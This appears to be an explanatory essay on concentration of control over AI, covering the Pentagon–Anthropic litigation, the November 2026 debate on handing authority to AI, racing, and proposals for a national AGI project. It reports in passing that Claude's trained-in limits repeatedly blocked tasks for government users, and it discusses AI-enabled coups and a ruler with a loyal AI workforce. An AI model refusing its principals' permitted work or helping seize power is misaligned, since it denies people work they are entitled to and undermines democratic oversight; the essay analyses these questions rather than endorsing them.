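In 1983, tests at a Soviet nuclear power station at Ignalina, in Lithuania, showed that lowering the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it. The designers knew this, but secrecy kept the operators of other reactors of the same type from getting a proper warning. The flaw contributed to the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident in history, which the Soviet Union had the knowledge to prevent.

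Something similar could happen with a model that only its developer can examine. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) recounts a November 2026 Axios report in which more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI described employees' doubts about whether some internal models were safe to release at all. The public can't judge whether these doubts are justified. Holding a model back also doesn't remove the danger if the company uses that model to build the next one.

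Amodei's plan for outside evaluators is meant to deal with this. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI has made the same commitment as Anthropic. Evaluators like these could have found the reactor flaw, but finding a mistake is not enough to stop it. They would also need the right to tell the public or a regulator, and someone outside the company would need the power to order a halt.

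Concentration also makes each mistake affect more people. If every bank assesses loans with the same model, an error in it affects all their customers, and no bank produces different results that might expose it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears more broadly that nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more because the systems that run them will have become too complicated. Even an honest government would then struggle to notice its mistakes.

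### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but still refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system can select and attack a target by itself.

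Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed. Amodei told the Pentagon that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

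Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, because the government had relied on two laws that different courts review. They reached opposite conclusions:

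| Question | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the company get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Result | The court set aside the designation and the wider ban on contractors | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain |

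The appeals court's majority judged the government's motive by timing. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon acted against it only when negotiations failed. Lin relied on what officials did afterwards. They kept seeking a contract and discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which would be strange if they really thought the company might sabotage its software.

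The courts also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. Lin noted that the government had conceded Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running on national security systems. The two restrictions were only contract terms, which the company could not enforce by technical means. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) focused on the other limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. A disagreement over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

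At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true, but it also applies to Claude's competitors, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than they were. The Pentagon has a better argument, which is that it needs to know before an operation that its equipment will work. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objecting to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

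The appeals court also had to decide what Congress meant by a supply chain risk. The law defines it as the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The acts listed before "otherwise" sound like the work of a spy or saboteur, whereas Anthropic had openly stated its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the Pentagon's action. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to other threats.

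On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling would let the Pentagon punish any American firm that refuses its demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

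In this dispute, a powerful company and a powerful government restrained each other, while the public had no direct part. Americans who oppose mass surveillance benefited from Anthropic's refusal, but they could not have required it. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Competition between suppliers protects the government from high prices, but here it also makes it easier for the government to avoid ethical limits.

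The ruling also makes one of Forethought's safeguards harder to adopt. A company that trains its models to refuse certain government orders may now lose government work, even if its aim is to prevent a coup. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would solve this problem, and voters could change it. Amodei has called for new legislation on AI surveillance, or even a constitutional amendment.

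### The November argument over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. They reason that if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, insisting on human control would lead to avoidable deaths. They usually give self-driving cars as an example.

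Other AI leaders had already objected to the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said "I want people to have the agency over the future". Ball called the belief in a handover a "silent consensus" and told Mills it was very common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. Elon Musk has long predicted that people will be "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI. He also backs technology to connect brains with computers so that people can keep up.

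Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

Amodei called letting AI govern "a terrible idea", but distinguished it from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*, reports that Amodei has mixed views on such automation, and would accept limits on AI that builds other AI and on automation that destroys jobs too quickly. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's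 AI business, agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

Earlier, in February, he spoke of wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, although he has also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they decide worse. In a 2024 essay, he imagined AI systems distributing economic resources by their own judgement of what to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. That sounds more like governing than completing a task. The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

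These companies have similar public positions. Altman also called a gradual handover "a terrible idea", and all of them sell systems that do more and more without supervision. The distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, except when the tasks are the work of government. If one AI system chooses which taxpayers to audit, another decides their appeals and a third drafts the rules, together they run the tax system, even though each only completes a task. The important questions are whether a person with authority can understand and reverse the decisions, and whether the public can replace that person.

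### How racing concentrates control

Fear of a rival gives governments and companies a reason to keep secrets and give fewer people access to their work, because a developer that publishes its methods helps China catch up. The same secrecy stops journalists, academics and most members of Congress from learning what the systems can do. Some secrecy is justified, since theft would reduce the lead, but a government can protect a model's weights without hiding its rules for deciding which models to examine.

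Racing also makes emergency powers easier to defend. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's action while the case went on, partly because it did not want judges to manage military purchases "during an active military conflict". The government acted with similar speed when it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June. Emergency powers are least dangerous when the emergency has an obvious end, as most wars do, but a race to stay ahead in AI may not have one.

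Finally, countries that fear losing have a reason to merge their efforts. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Amodei's plan for pacing AI requires companies to agree on standards and limits. Such agreements could make development safer, but the companies can also coordinate against customers and new competitors.

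In *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, Ball tells Berruezo (2026) that AI is not a race, though his former employers in the White House think it is.

### For and against a single national project

Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could manage superintelligence safely. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

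A single project could pool the chips that American companies now use to repeat one another's experiments. Its members would not need to cut safety work to beat each other, and a government could guard one set of model weights more easily than five. Elected leaders would also be in charge of the project, at least formally, which is not true of a private company.

The case for fewer developers is strongest for misuse, because it can take only one careless developer to release something dangerous. If ten developers each have a 2% chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 18%, compared with 2% for a single developer. But an American merger would not affect Chinese companies. If three of the ten were American and merged, eight developers would remain and the risk would fall only to about 15%. The merged project would probably also be further ahead, making it a more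 tempting target for theft or attack.

The advice for preventing a seizure of power is the opposite. Forethought considers a coup much more likely if there is only one leading project, because nobody else would have AI good enough to detect or resist it. It advises governments to avoid centralising development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to build protections against a coup into any project they create. The Manhattan Project is a poor model for such protections because only a few members of Congress knew what it was for, and Harry Truman got a full briefing only after he became president.

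Governments can reduce misuse without putting all AI development under one command. They can require all developers to meet the same security standards, and give courts, legislators and independent testers access to the best models without giving anyone the weights. This would be less efficient than a single project, and the companies would still compete, but no one person could direct all the work.

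People who favour racing also reply that even highly concentrated control in the United States would be safer than letting an autocracy lead. Amodei argues that democracies should use AI against autocracies in every way except those that would make them more like autocracies. The Decoder reports that he rules out mass surveillance and propaganda directed at a democracy's own people. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge, but fears that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

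This reply is somewhat persuasive for now. Anthropic took the American government to court and won one of its two cases, while a Chinese company that defied the army would have much less protection. But even if a democracy should lead, it does not follow that it must concentrate control to stay ahead. Several competing companies built the present American lead. The comparison also assumes that the democracy survives, and an army loyal to one leader would be among the greatest threats to its survival.

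### Frey's argument that central control stifles discovery

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the Oxford economist Frey (2025) argues that if concentrated control damaged a country's politics, the country would also lose its lead in the long run. He argues that centralised systems are good at exploiting existing technology, but that discovery needs many people to try different things without asking permission.

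His main case is the Soviet Union. After it launched the first satellite and put the first man in space, the economist Paul Samuelson predicted that its economy would overtake America's. Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, thought computers could do the work of markets. The Soviet government built a counterpart to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, but officials there controlled what inventors worked on. In California, engineers moved between start-ups that were running many experiments at once. Soviet planners could judge whether a steelworks was doing badly, because they knew what it should produce. They had no such standard for a new technology, so they could neither identify good ideas nor punish poor work.

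Frey makes a similar argument about Japan, a case Ding also uses. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than Americans, thanks to close coordination between manufacturers and suppliers. Frey thinks this coordination later kept out the newcomers who might have built a software industry. In the United States, by contrast, competition law had forced IBM to sell its software separately and had broken up the telephone monopoly AT&T. Ding puts more weight on the supply of skilled people. Japan's history fits both explanations, so we can't use it to choose between them.

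Frey applies this to the United States as well as China. He cites Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, who attribute the growing concentration of American industries more to lobbying by established firms than to the natural advantages of size. If AI companies captured their regulators, the rules could keep out start-ups with better ideas. The country would then lose some of its ability to discover things, even if its existing companies stayed profitable.

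Part of Frey's argument about AI is now out of date. He wrote in 2025 that much larger language models still scored only about 5% on ARC, a reasoning test, and doubted that scale would produce true breakthroughs. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on a harder version. That month a mathematician at Anthropic also used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. These results show that large companies can use AI to discover new things. Frey could reply that these companies compete with one another and that much of the recent progress came from new training methods, not from scale alone.

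AI may also weaken the mechanism Frey describes, because one organisation can now set thousands of AI agents to work on different ideas, whereas Soviet officials had to choose a few. But the same managers still decide which results to pursue, so an idea that would make their own product obsolete has a better chance at a rival.

### Testing the argument on China and on wartime projects

China's government is more centralised than America's, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. In October, one Chinese model briefly outscored most of its American rivals on an index. This conflicts with a simple version of Frey's argument, in which authoritarian countries fall far behind at the frontier.

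Frey's actual claim is easier to defend. He observes that the most innovative Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, are private firms without strong political connections. They compete with one another much as American firms do. He also expects centralised countries to be good at catching up, and following the leader by a few months is a form of catching up. But his theory can then explain both Chinese success and failure. A better test would be whether Chinese companies keep inventing methods that others copy, as DeepSeek has done, while the party tightens its control over them.

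Stanger writes that the United States can beat China at the frontier, but "what it cannot do is beat China at centralization". An authoritarian government already concentrates power and faces no political backlash at home for doing so. She advises the United States to rely on variety, which China's leaders cannot copy without losing control. China's internet regulator reviews models before release and settles the real terms privately with a few large companies. Stanger thinks the secret American review scheme has begun to resemble this process.

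The Second World War is a strong counterexample to her claim, because the United States was better at central organisation than Nazi Germany. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and built a bomb in three years, while rival German agencies ran separate nuclear programmes and never built a working reactor. American officials also organised about twenty companies to mass-produce penicillin, and had enough for the Allied wounded by the Normandy landings. Dictatorships often concentrate power in one man while his subordinates compete for resources.

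These projects fit Frey's theory fairly well, because they had clear goals and relied on known science. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. But the Manhattan Project still had a lot to discover. It tried several ways of making bomb fuel at the same time, and when its first design for a plutonium bomb failed in 1944, its scientists switched to another. Central funding can work well if the people in charge allow different approaches and admit failure quickly.

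A government could therefore probably merge its AI companies and keep a lead for a few years, especially if it knew what it wanted to build. The damage would come later, as good researchers left, newcomers gave up and nobody told the leaders that their favourite project was failing. A rival only a few months behind might not wait long enough to benefit from this damage.

A nation's decline would not necessarily restore its people's power either. North Korea's economy has fallen far behind South Korea's, but the Kim family has ruled it since 1948. Even the Kims need soldiers and workers. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce would need far fewer, and could stay in power through a longer decline.
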